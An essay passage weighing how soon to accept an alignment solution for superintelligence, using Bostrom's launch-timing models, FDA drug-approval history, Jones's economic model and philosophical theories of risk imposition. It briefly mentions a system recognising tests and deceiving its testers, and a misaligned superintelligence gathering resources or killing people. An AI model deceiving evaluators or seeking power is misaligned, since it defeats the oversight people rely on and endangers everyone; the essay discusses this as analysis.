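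When acceptance comes too late, the clearest losses fall on sick and old people in countries with good hospitals. They can already get most existing treatments but lack a cure for dementia or pancreatic cancer. For the poorest people, the loss depends more on whether AI would make care cheaper or raise their incomes.

### What narrower AI can do

Like the World Bank's "small AI", Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can improve health without anyone having to trust a superintelligence. It predicts the shapes of proteins and has given biologists predicted structures for more than 200 million of them. It cannot plan or act in the world, so researchers could use it without first solving alignment.

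Bostrom acknowledges that specialised AI or ordinary medical research might produce a treatment for ageing before anyone deploys superintelligence. If people could see such a treatment coming, he thinks it might make sense to postpone superintelligence for decades, because most people alive today could survive the wait. He varies death rates in his models to show how this would change the best launch time, but does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. That probability matters a great deal, because people lose less by waiting for the most powerful systems if narrower ones can achieve more in the meantime.

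This substitution has limits. A tool that predicts protein structures does not decide which disease to study, design the trials or work out why a drug failed. An AI that could run a whole research programme would need to plan over long periods and act with little supervision, and those abilities make alignment hard. Restricting it to medicine might reduce the danger, but people would still have to rely on the restrictions working.

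A rough formula combines these steps:

deaths per day of delay = 170,000 × *a* × *b* × *c*.

Here *a* is the share of deaths that powerful AI would eventually prevent. Of those deaths, *b* is the share that would happen because the invention came later, rather than because people were still waiting for a clinic or for money. Of the deaths in *b*, *c* is the share that narrower AI and ordinary research would not prevent. If *a* is 50%, *b* is 60% and *c* is two thirds, each day of delay leads to 34,000 more deaths, or about 12.4 million for a year of delay. If the values are 20%, 50% and 50%, each day leads to 8,500 more deaths, or about 3.1 million for a year.

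Nobody knows the right values to use in the formula, which applies only while people withhold acceptance from a solution that works. It also leaves out illness and poverty that do not kill. Even so, late acceptance can cause losses comparable to those from premature acceptance. At 12.4 million deaths a year, a delay of about six and a half years would mean 80 million deaths, the same as the expected number from a 1% risk of extinction.

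### Drug approval and the AIDS activists

Drug regulators have faced both errors for decades. If they approve a drug that does not work, patients suffer its side effects without benefit, and if they reject or delay one that works, patients go without it.

In the 1980s people with AIDS made the late acceptance of drugs a political issue. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first AIDS drug, AZT, in March 1987, after researchers stopped a trial early because 19 patients on the placebo had died, compared with one on the drug. Activists wanted the agency to move faster on other treatments. In October 1988 more than a thousand protesters from the group ACT UP and its allies surrounded the FDA's headquarters, some carrying cardboard tombstones on which they blamed the agency for patients' deaths. They argued that people who would soon die anyway should be free to try drugs before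 testing was complete.

The FDA adopted faster procedures for life-threatening illnesses, and in 1992 it began approving some drugs based on early signs of benefit, such as a laboratory measurement, before trials had shown that patients lived longer. But results from a large European trial, reported in 1993, showed that giving AZT to people who did not yet have symptoms brought them no lasting survival benefit. In 1994 some activists from the Treatment Action Group, which had grown out of ACT UP, asked the FDA to require a larger trial of a promising new drug, saquinavir, before approving it. They had come to worry that patients would get drugs quickly without anyone finding out how well the drugs worked.

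### How strict should drug trials be?

In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated how strict a drug trial should be for each of 25 deadly diseases. Conventional trials give a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing, however severe the disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo instead looked for the trial size and passing mark that would minimize expected harm to patients.

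They measured the harm of a useless drug by the average severity of side effects from medical treatment in the United States, which was 0.07 on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). They measured the harm of missing a good drug by the severity of the disease under existing treatments. They also counted harm during the trial itself, because a longer trial exposes more volunteers to a useless drug and keeps other patients waiting for a good one. They assumed that each drug had a 50% chance of working, before seeing any trial results.

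The last column of the table below shows how likely it must be, after the trial, that the drug works. It comes from the earlier threshold formula, where *E* is the harm of side effects and *L* is the severity of the disease.

| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing for a useless drug | Probability needed for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 13% |
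| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 28% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 41% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 58% |

The conventional standard is therefore much too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer. The published version of the analysis, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gave ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The figure for HIV is close to the conventional standard because the severity data come from 2010, when American patients already had good drugs. In 1988 the disease was almost always fatal, so the same method would have supported the activists' demand for a looser standard.

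If half of all candidate drugs work, about 22% of the pancreatic cancer drugs that passed the recommended trial, with its looser standard, would be useless, compared with about 3% under a conventional trial. Patients would accept more useless drugs in return for missing fewer good ones.

FEE, an American free-market group, argues that the analysis still understates the harm of strict rules, because expensive trials discourage companies from developing drugs at all. The saquinavir dispute suggests that lenient rules can also do harm, since a company that can sell a drug after a small trial has less reason to run a large one.

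### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A dying patient can reasonably choose a drug that has only a 10% chance of working, because the patient bears most of the harm if it fails. Bostrom's surgical patient is in the same position, since the operation endangers only the patient. A failed alignment solution for superintelligence would endanger everyone, and could kill people who never wanted the system, including healthy children with decades to live.

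Drugs can also harm people who don't take them. Overuse of antibiotics can breed resistant bacteria that infect other people, and the weakened virus in oral polio vaccine has occasionally spread and paralysed unvaccinated children. Regulators take into account such effects, which are usually small compared with the effects on patients.

Regulators can also test a drug on a few hundred people and withdraw it later if it proves harmful, but a misaligned superintelligence might make both limited testing and withdrawal impossible. And regulators know much more before a trial starts. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) endorses the FDA's description of a trial's starting probability as information from before the study. For a new cancer drug, that information can include laboratory results and trials of similar drugs. Nobody has a record of earlier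 superintelligences from which to estimate how often an alignment solution works.

The drug case supports Rudner's point that the strength of evidence required should depend on how serious a mistake would be. But it gives no reason to apply the 9% threshold for pancreatic cancer to alignment, because *E* would include the lives of everyone else.

### Why the victims of delay are hard to see

In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling observed that people will send money to save a particular sick girl, but few will mind if low tax revenue makes hospitals slightly worse and causes a barely noticeable rise in preventable deaths. The people who die because of the worse hospitals are statistical victims, which means we can estimate how many there are but can't say who they are.

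Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic tested this difference in an experiment published in 2007. They let people donate part of a $5 payment to fight hunger in Africa. People who read about one seven-year-old girl gave an average of $2.38, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14.

Drug regulators face a similar imbalance. Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. In 1962, President Kennedy gave a medal to Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who had refused to approve it. When a regulator delays a good drug, patients die of the disease they already had, and their families usually have no reason to blame the regulator. People can also sue a company over a harmful drug, but not over a treatment that never reached the market.

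The poorest victims are even harder to identify. Only about 12 million of the 61 million people who died in 2023 had a death record with meaningful information about the cause, according to WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026). Low-income countries account for 31% of deaths among young children but only 14% of the data points that UNICEF uses to estimate child mortality.

AIDS activists overcame some of this invisibility because they were the patients, knew the names of the drugs they wanted and could organise before they died. A person who might develop dementia in 2045 cannot campaign for a drug that no one has invented. Researchers could estimate the deaths from South Africa's delay because patients elsewhere were already taking the drugs. If every country withheld acceptance from a working alignment solution, researchers would have no such comparison. People could then easily ignore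 the harm from the delay, but advocates of speed could also exaggerate it without anyone being able to prove them wrong.

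## How age, illness and poverty change the risk worth taking

Someone who will probably die within a few years has less to lose from a failed alignment solution than a healthy 20-year-old, and less time to wait for a better one. Bostrom's mathematical models of this trade-off count only the interests of people alive today. He uses them to find when superintelligence should be deployed to give those people the longest or best lives on average. Deploying it means accepting whatever alignment solution exists by then.

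### Launching now or never

The simplest model allows only two choices, launching now or never launching. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, roughly the difference between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live another 1,400 years on average. Let *x* be the probability that launching kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means

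*x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The highest risk worth taking is 1 minus the ratio of life expectancy without superintelligence to life expectancy with it. The same formula gives a threshold for each age group.

| Years left without superintelligence | Threshold if it raises this to 1,400 years | Threshold if it adds 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.4% | 71% |
| 40 | 97.1% | 33% |
| 60 | 95.7% | 25% |

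Age hardly affects the risk worth taking when the possible gain is 1,400 years of life. If the gain is only 20 years, someone with 8 years left benefits from taking a 70% risk of death, but someone with 60 years left should refuse it. The old and the young therefore disagree most if AI improves treatments for particular diseases without stopping ageing.

Illness and poverty also matter, because they lower the quality of the life a person puts at risk. Bostrom accounts for this by weighting each year by its quality. For someone with 40 years left who would gain 20 more, the highest risk worth taking rises from 33% to 67% if life after the launch is twice as good as before, and to 93% if it is ten times as good.

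### Waiting while the risk falls

People can also launch later, after more safety research. If they wait *t* years, their expected remaining life is

(1 − e<sup>−*mt*</sup>)/*m* + e<sup>−*mt*</sup> × (1 − *P*) × 1,400.

Here *m* is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40 in this model) and *P* is the risk of catastrophe at launch. The first term is the years people can expect to live before the launch. The second term is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the years gained. The table shows the wait that makes the total largest.

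| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% | Risk now 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

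(The paper has 14.3 years where the table above has 31.4. A reader of Bostrom's post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, noticed that his formula gives the higher figure.)

Waiting longest makes sense when the risk is high and research reduces it slowly. If research reduces the risk quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it barely reduces the risk, waiting gains people little.

Bostrom then adds three refinements. The first discounts future life by 3% a year, so a year of life a century from now counts for about 5% as much as a year now. The second treats life after the launch as twice as good. The third makes each extra year worth less than the one before, since few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. The next table shows the effect of adding these refinements one at a time. The second column uses his values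 for the choice between launching now and never launching, and the waiting times are based on the assumption that research reduces the risk by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Highest risk worth taking, if the alternative is never | Wait if the risk is 20% now | Wait if the risk is 50% now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Plus discounting | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
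| Plus better quality of life | 72% | No wait | 6.7 years |
| Plus diminishing value | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The 97% figure depends on people caring as much about their thirteenth century of life as about the next decade. Discounting later years modestly lowers it to 44%. The best wait changes much less, at least when research makes steady progress, but it can change a lot when progress is slow. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, people should launch immediately when every year counts equally, but discounting alone makes the best wait 29 years.

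### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

The analysis so far has assumed that safety progresses at a constant rate. Bostrom expects progress to speed up once developers have a system they could launch, because they can then study it and use it to help with the research. Progress would slow again once they had solved the easiest problems.

In one of his scenarios, developers need five years to build the system, during which research reduces the risk by 5% a year. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for the following year, then much more slowly. If launching today would carry a 20% risk, the best plan is to pause for about nine months once the system is ready. If the five years could also be shortened, the best plan would be to build the system at once and pause for 1.3 years. The launch would then come about four and a half years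 sooner, with a risk of about 10% instead of 9%.

Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have the system, then possibly pause before deploying it widely. The strategy depends on rapid progress on safety once the system exists. If the system can recognise tests and deceive its testers, researchers may learn much less from studying it than he assumes. A company with a finished product and large debts may also find it hard to pause for a year.

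He also models what happens when nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. Developers test it repeatedly, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its actual risk, so a system with a 20% chance of causing extinction passes four times out of five. The best strategy is to launch sooner after passes and later after failures. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly increases the risk. Even weak tests help on average, but only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans when a system fails a test.

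Bostrom says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. A badly run pause, for example, could push development into secret military projects or turn into a permanent ban.

### When each group should want to launch

A simpler rule shows why people of different ages should want different dates. It is the earlier rule for governments, with a person's own yearly chance of dying, *d*, in place of the chance of a national or global disaster. If *P* is the current risk and *k* the yearly rate at which research reduces it, waiting is worthwhile as long as

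*kP*/(1 − *P*) > *d*.

Suppose *P* is 20% and *k* is 0.2. The left side is then 5%, so anyone with a higher yearly chance of dying should want to launch now. That includes people in their mid-eighties in rich countries, whose chance is typically 10%. Someone in their early seventies, with a chance of about 2%, should wait about 4 years, until the risk from launching falls to 9%. A young adult with a 0.1% chance should wait about 18 years, until that risk falls to 0.5%.

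The table shows each person's chance of living to see a successful launch.

| Yearly chance of dying | Launch now | Launch in 4 years | Launch in 18 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 61% | 16% |
| 2% | 80% | 84% | 69% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 91% | 98% |

No launch date suits everyone, even if everyone agrees about the facts. Waiting 18 years would take away most of the oldest person's chance of benefiting, while launching now would expose the youngest to a 20% risk of death that they could almost entirely avoid by waiting.

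The simplified rule ignores the value of the years before the launch because it assumes success is worth far more. This is reasonable for a prize of 1,400 years but not for one of 20. Under Bostrom's fuller formula, someone with 60 years left should wait about 5 years for the larger prize and about 12 for the smaller. The simplified rule also keeps each person's death rate constant, although the young adult will be middle-aged after 18 years. It leaves out discounting and quality of life, and assumes that everyone knows *P* and *k* and that a successful launch saves everyone still alive.

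### Giving priority to the worse off

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because sick and poor people have less to lose and more to gain, and sick and old people are less able to wait for better odds.

Giving extra weight to a small group's interests can change the best launch date by several years. In a population where one person in ten has a 10% yearly chance of dying and the rest have a 0.1% chance, the date that lets the most people see a successful launch is about 11 years away. If each sick person counts three times as much as each healthy person, the best date is about 4 years away.

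Priority for the worse off is different from the diminishing value of extra years. A poor person may benefit more from $100 than a rich person would, which is a reason to give it to them even if everyone's benefits count equally. A prioritarian would favour the poor person even if both would benefit by the same amount.

Poor countries complicate the argument because their populations are young, and young people have more reason to wait. Bostrom replies that people in poor countries still have fewer years left on average. The difference in remaining years is much smaller than the gap in life expectancy at birth, which can exceed 25 years. A prioritarian also has other ways to help the poor. Many of the worst-off children will die of conditions that existing vaccines and clinics could prevent, and paying for that care would put nobody else at risk.

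Whether old people are worse off than young people depends on how one counts a lifespan. Bostrom considers four ways.

| What counts | Who is worse off | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Years left | The old and the sick | Earlier |
| Years already had | The young | Later |
| Total years | People whose whole lives will be short | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| A "full cup" of about 70 years | People who may die before 70 | Much later |

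He rejects judging people's claims by how many years they have already lived. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 without a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. The 10-year-old does not seem to have a stronger claim just because they have lived less so far. Counting total years of life gives them equal claims, since both will die at 30 if untreated. It also favours a 20-year-old over an 80-year-old when each has five years left, as most people probably would.

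In rich countries, judging who is worst off by total years of life usually favours an earlier launch, because today's young people can expect decades of medical progress and so longer lives than people who are now old. In poor countries, many children die very young, so the youngest may be among the worst off. Bostrom leaves the overall effect open.

On the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is bad, but living far beyond 70 does not make a person much better off. Success is then less valuable, because most of the 1,400 years would count for little. The young also lose more from a failed launch than the old, who have already had their full share. Bostrom thinks the view appeals to people because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one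 month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study shows that old people value their lives even when they are ill, but not that they would want centuries more or that society owes them as much help as it owes a child.

People also care about each other, so a grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while her grandson might want an earlier one for hers. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. He notes that people who take part in a successful launch might gain disproportionate profits and glory, but he otherwise leaves aside who would profit.

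### What people want, and future generations

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that the models measure people's wellbeing and ignore most of what they want. He thinks an average person would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. Even if people are confused about their own interests, he considers it unacceptable paternalism to expose them to a 95% risk of death for their own good. He also criticises the paper he is responding to for not discussing consent.

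Many people may not want extreme longevity. If superintelligence added no years but made life twice as good, the launch-or-never rule would still give a risk threshold of 50%. Hardly anyone would accept that risk for a better life, so the rule is missing something about how people view death. Bostrom's adjustment for diminishing value lowers the threshold only to about 40%.

Häggström's other main objection concerns future generations. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, on which only effects on people who exist, or will exist anyway, count for or against a choice. Its defenders argue that nobody misses out if a couple decides not to have a child. On an impersonal view, the loss of future lives also counts, even if those people's existence depends on the choice. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on the impersonal view, even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction.

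An impersonal planner could still use the waiting rule by setting *d* to humanity's yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If that risk is 0.1%, the planner should wait about 18 years, the same as the young adult. If it is 0.01%, the best wait is about 30 years. A healthy young person who cares only about their own survival may therefore want to wait about as long as someone who cares about all future generations.

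Even a little concern for future generations can delay the best launch date by years. One LessWrong reader reran Bostrom's timing model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best launch date moves from 8 months away to 11 years away. People would still expect to live about 1,008 more years, compared with 1,120, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. In these models, existing people gain slightly from hurrying, but people who might live later lose a lot.

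In the same discussion, another critic argued that, on the person-affecting view, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. The critic also thought almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive went on to live happily. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might live in the distant future, so the person-affecting view is closer to how governments behave. He also said he endorses it only as one part of a more complicated ethical view. That makes the models worth studying, but people who give any weight to the other parts should expect a later date than the models produce.

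### The 97% gamble

A footnote in the paper allows the risk to stand for the expected share of people who would die. A LessWrong critic used it to construct an offer in which 97% of humanity is killed now, for certain, and the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years. Under the launch-or-never rule, this offer is as good as a 97% chance of extinction. Almost everyone would find the offer horrible, and the critic argues that the chance of extinction is even worse, because survivors of the killing could rebuild.

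Bostrom answered that the simple model was meant to show only that life expectancy rises for any risk up to 97%, not that such a risk is "acceptable". This is his considered position, though two of the paper's tables are headed "Acceptable AI-risk". He added that the later models include some of what the simple one leaves out, and that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same.

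The critic replied that the later models still produce high risks. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch in the basic timing model is when the risk reaches 32%. Bostrom's distinction between killing and allowing progress does not fully answer this objection, because a developer who launches a system does more than allow progress. But the critic's offer sacrifices most people to benefit a few, which makes it importantly different from a launch, where everyone shares the chance of success.

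Another objection is that not everyone would receive the cure. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average remaining life would rise from 40 years to about 40.0005. The launch-or-never rule would then allow a risk of only about 1 in 80,000. Less extreme inequality has a surprisingly small effect because the gain is so large. If one person in ten received the cure, the rule, applied to average remaining life, would still allow a 77% risk. But a person who knew they would never receive it, and whose life would not improve in other ways, should refuse any risk. Poor countries have often waited years for new medicines, so the people the prioritarian argument is supposed to help could gain the least.

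Failure might also be better or worse than everyone dying. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case people could tolerate a higher chance of misalignment. His critics on LessWrong mention permanent servitude, which would reduce the risk people could tolerate.

### Risking extinction for economic growth

The Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs economic growth from AI against the risk of human extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his basic example, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year, but each year of use carries a 1% chance of extinction. Society chooses how long to use AI before switching it off and keeping the wealth already gained.

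Jones starts from the estimate that people value a year of life at about six times their yearly consumption. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop taking the risk when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption, because ten is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

How long society should use AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, society should use AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has risen about 55-fold and the accumulated risk of extinction is 33%. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the accumulated risk is about 4%.

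In this second case, someone who consumes half the average amount would want to continue for about 11 years and accept a risk of about 11%. Someone who consumes twice the average would not want to start, since a year of their life is already worth 13 times their yearly consumption. This supports Bostrom's claim that the poor can reasonably accept more risk, but only if they share in the growth.

The case for taking very large risks rests mainly on longer lives, because wealth alone cannot justify risks as high as Bostrom's. In the second case, even unlimited consumption would make a year of life only one sixth better than it is now, which justifies a one-off risk of at most 1 in 7. Doubling everyone's remaining life would justify a 50% risk under the launch-or-never rule. Bostrom notes that Jones also found that people should tolerate much more risk if AI reduces death rates.

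In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones estimates that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of a year's output during the COVID-19 pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He concludes that spending at least 1% of output a year on reducing AI risk is justified even if future generations are given no weight. Such spending could ease the conflict between old and young, because faster safety research lets people launch AI at a lower risk without a long wait.

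### The Faust parameter

In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on AI safety at OpenAI, proposed a simpler way to compare attitudes. A person's "Faust parameter" is the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept so that humanity could learn the answers to its greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 2%.

Aaronson's figure is far below Bostrom's 97%, partly because the potential gain is knowledge rather than a very long life. Aaronson's figure is also a personal judgement about one gamble, while Bostrom's follows from assumptions about life expectancy.

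A 2% risk adds up to about 51% if people take it at each of 35 independent releases. Someone willing to accept 2% in total should allow a risk of only about 1 in 1,700 at each release. Jones's 40 years of AI use are dangerous for the same reason, even though each year adds only 1%.

Bostrom avoids this problem by modeling a single launch that settles the matter, although he acknowledges that deployment may be gradual. The risks of successive releases may also be correlated. If one hidden flaw in a shared alignment method accounts for most of the danger, surviving several releases is some evidence that the flaw does not exist, and the total risk is lower than calculated. But if the flaw causes harm only in more capable systems, earlier successes are little evidence that the next release is safe.

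## When one person may put another at risk

Bostrom's and Jones's models average people's prospects, so a large enough gain for one person can make up for a danger to someone else. Most professional risk analysts similarly approve an activity if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, uses a gas leak at a chemical factory to show what this method leaves out. Only one repairman can fix the leak, and he would have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion just after finishing the job. The manager's alternative is to release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 from sending the repairman and 10 from releasing the gas, so the method favours sending him. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse, because sending the repairman would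 be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

This is a hard case for Hansson because, if the neighbours' risks are independent, releasing the gas will almost certainly kill somebody, and the neighbours have rights too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more convincing version, a choice between a 90% risk for one person and a 1% risk for each of 100 people. Spreading the danger seems reasonable there, even though it raises the expected number of deaths from 0.9 to 1.

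Totals also don't show who benefits. Hansson describes a polluting factory that makes Sweden as a whole better off. Its neighbours bear all of the health risk and get only a small share of the money, but the factory would pass a standard analysis.

The method has a good defence when people face the same kind of choice many times. If compulsory seat belts reduce expected road deaths in a region from 400 to 300 a year, about 100 more people will actually survive each year, because chance variations cancel out. This defence does not work for extinction, since nobody would be left to benefit from better luck later. Hansson makes the same point about nuclear war.

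### A right not to be put at risk

Another view is that each person has a right not to be put at risk by others. Martin Smith's *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* (2024) illustrates this with someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping man. The gun does not fire, and the man never finds out. He has suffered no harm, but the player has clearly wronged him, and a bystander could rightly have used force to stop the player.

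The player would have wronged the man even if the gun had been empty, as long as the player could not have known that. Klaus Steigleder (2012) argues in *Risk and Rights* that such acts should be judged by the danger a reasonable person would have assumed beforehand. A developer who launches a powerful system on weak evidence could therefore wrong people even if the alignment solution turned out to work.

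The main difficulty is to say how far the right extends. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm can be and still violate someone's rights. If any chance is enough, nobody may drive, because every driver slightly raises each pedestrian's chance of dying. Nobody may make toast either, because it could start a fire that kills a neighbour. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. According to a project page from Stockholm University, Nozick discussed two solutions, neither of them entirely satisfactory: banning all risky actions, or allowing them and compensating anyone whose rights they end up violating.

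The obvious fix is to limit the right to risks above a certain probability. Nozick thought this looked arbitrary. People who believe in rights usually say that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. Since they set no minimum size for certain harms, it is unclear why they should set a minimum probability for risks. Hansson accepts that a small chance of a large harm differs from a small harm, but he finds no basis in theories of rights for choosing the cut-off.

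Smith shows that a cut-off also gives the wrong answer in particular cases. Suppose the cut-off is 1 in 500,000. Someone who picks at random from 100,000 six-shot revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet, may play Russian roulette on a stranger, because the chance of killing the stranger is 1 in 600,000. In another case, a man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. Dumping it in a pond would give one neighbour a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, and dumping it in a river would give each of a million people a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. With a cut-off between those figures, dumping it in the river violates nobody's rights, although it has a 63% chance of harming at least one person.

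A developer could get around a cut-off in the same way by spreading the danger over many releases, each just below it.

### Attempts to save the right

David McCarthy, another philosopher, accepts that every risk infringes a right, but says that good enough reasons can justify the infringement. This permits driving and making toast. Smith replies that it makes rights too weak, because wanting toast would then be enough to override one.

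The legal philosopher John Oberdiek explains the right differently, in terms of autonomy. He compares imposing a risk to setting a trap, which takes away safe options even if the person never steps in it. In a 2018 review of Oberdiek's book *Imposing Risk* for the online law journal Jotwell, Kenneth Simons objects that some risks do not work this way. A surgeon might leave a sponge inside a patient, and it could cause fatal bleeding at any time, whatever the patient does. The sponge makes none of the patient's choices less safe than the others, but the patient still has a serious complaint. A misaligned superintelligence would resemble the sponge, since most people could do nothing to make themselves safer.

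To avoid paralysis, Oberdiek judges an activity together with all others that have similar risks and benefits. Amish farmers who reject modern transport still gain from a general permission to take risks of that kind, so they cannot reasonably object to cars. Simons finds this promising but worries that it brings back the adding-up that Oberdiek rejects. Oberdiek's approach also gives little support to launching superintelligence early. Hardly any other activity could kill everyone, so people who never use AI would gain very little from a general permission to take such risks.

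Sune Holm distinguishes the cases by the agent's reasons, since the roulette player acts partly because the game endangers someone, while a person making toast does not. Smith answers with a man who has no wish to endanger anyone but plays roulette on a stranger because somebody has offered him toast for it. He behaves hardly any better than the first player. Developers do not want to endanger people either, so a test based on the agent's reasons would allow almost any launch.

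Smith's own solution depends on whether the harm would need a special explanation. A death caused by a toaster would need one, such as faulty wiring or a gas leak, but a death caused by a game of Russian roulette would not, however many revolvers there were. Smith suggests that the right protects people against harms that would be a normal result of the action. If Häggström is correct that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to gather resources, a catastrophe could be a normal result of launching a poorly aligned one, even if it was improbable. Smith's suggestion is harder to apply when researchers do not know why an alignment method works or how it might fail.

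Steigleder divides risks into two types. People may generally impose F-risks, or risks to freedom, because banning them would restrict people's actions too much. These include risks of minor harm, such as passing on a cold, and risks of serious harm to individuals that the person imposing them can control, such as those of careful driving. All other risks are W-risks, or risks to well-being, which people may not impose without a special justification. Catastrophic risks are always W-risks, even when they seem controllable.

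Steigleder allows three justifications for a W-risk: the people affected agree to it, it protects more important rights, or it is an unavoidable part of a practice that protects everyone from greater dangers. An advocate of early launch could appeal to the second on behalf of dying patients. Steigleder thinks a very good chance of saving people from near-certain harm might justify a smaller risk to others, but only in a particular emergency. Disease and ageing kill people every day, so they do not fit this exception well. To use the third justification, a developer would have to show that waiting was more dangerous for everyone.

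### Hansson's five rules

Hansson starts from the right not to be put at risk and asks when others may override it. He considers five rules in turn. Nobody may expose a person to a risk unless

1. a greater benefit outweighs it;
2. a greater benefit to that same person outweighs it;
3. it meets rule 2, or it belongs to a system in which several people face the same risk and this person gains more than they lose;
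4. it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to this person's advantage;
5. it belongs to "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

The first rule is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which lets one person's gain offset the danger to another. The second rule fixes this but leads to paralysis again. A resident of Stockholm gains nothing when a stranger drives to work, so the stranger would have to stay at home.

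The third rule lets people drive again. Each driver accepts some danger from the others and in return may endanger them to the same degree. But as Steigleder points out, this kind of exchange leaves out pedestrians and cyclists who never drive. It also works only between people who face the same risk. Hansson imagines two factories that make different products and pollute different towns. People in each town use what the other town's factory makes. Everyone could be better off, and the fourth rule allows such exchanges.

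But under the fourth rule, one class could live in safety while another did all the dangerous work, as long as the workers were slightly better off than they would be outside society. The fifth rule therefore gives each person a right to a fair share of the advantages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that such a system can be required to remove or make up for inequalities that disease and disability cause, which gives sick people a claim of their own.

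The fifth rule, Hansson's, also requires a developer to justify exposing each particular person to the risk, whereas cost-benefit analysis requires showing only that the risk as a whole is worth taking.

### Reciprocal and non-reciprocal risks

The exchange of risks behind the third rule is an older idea in law. George Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, used it to explain when someone who causes an accident should pay for the damage. Two aircraft flying near each other create a reciprocal risk, because each endangers the other to about the same degree. A plane flying over a house creates a non-reciprocal risk, because it could fall on the house but the house does not endanger it.

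Fletcher thought people should bear the ordinary risks that they all impose on one another, but should be able to recover losses from larger risks of a different kind. The dangers that pets and children create for neighbours roughly cancel out across a neighbourhood. Someone who brings an unruly horse into a city exceeds that shared level of risk, which makes the risk non-reciprocal. Such risks are not wrong in themselves. Flying is legal, for example, and Fletcher asked who should pay when a plane crashes.

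Two companies racing to build superintelligence are like the two aircraft, since each exposes the other to a similar danger, and everyone else is like the people on the ground. The developers would die in a catastrophe too, but that does not make the risk reciprocal, just as the risk to people on the ground is not reciprocal merely because the pilot may also die in a crash. It would be reciprocal only if everyone else endangered the developers to a similar degree.

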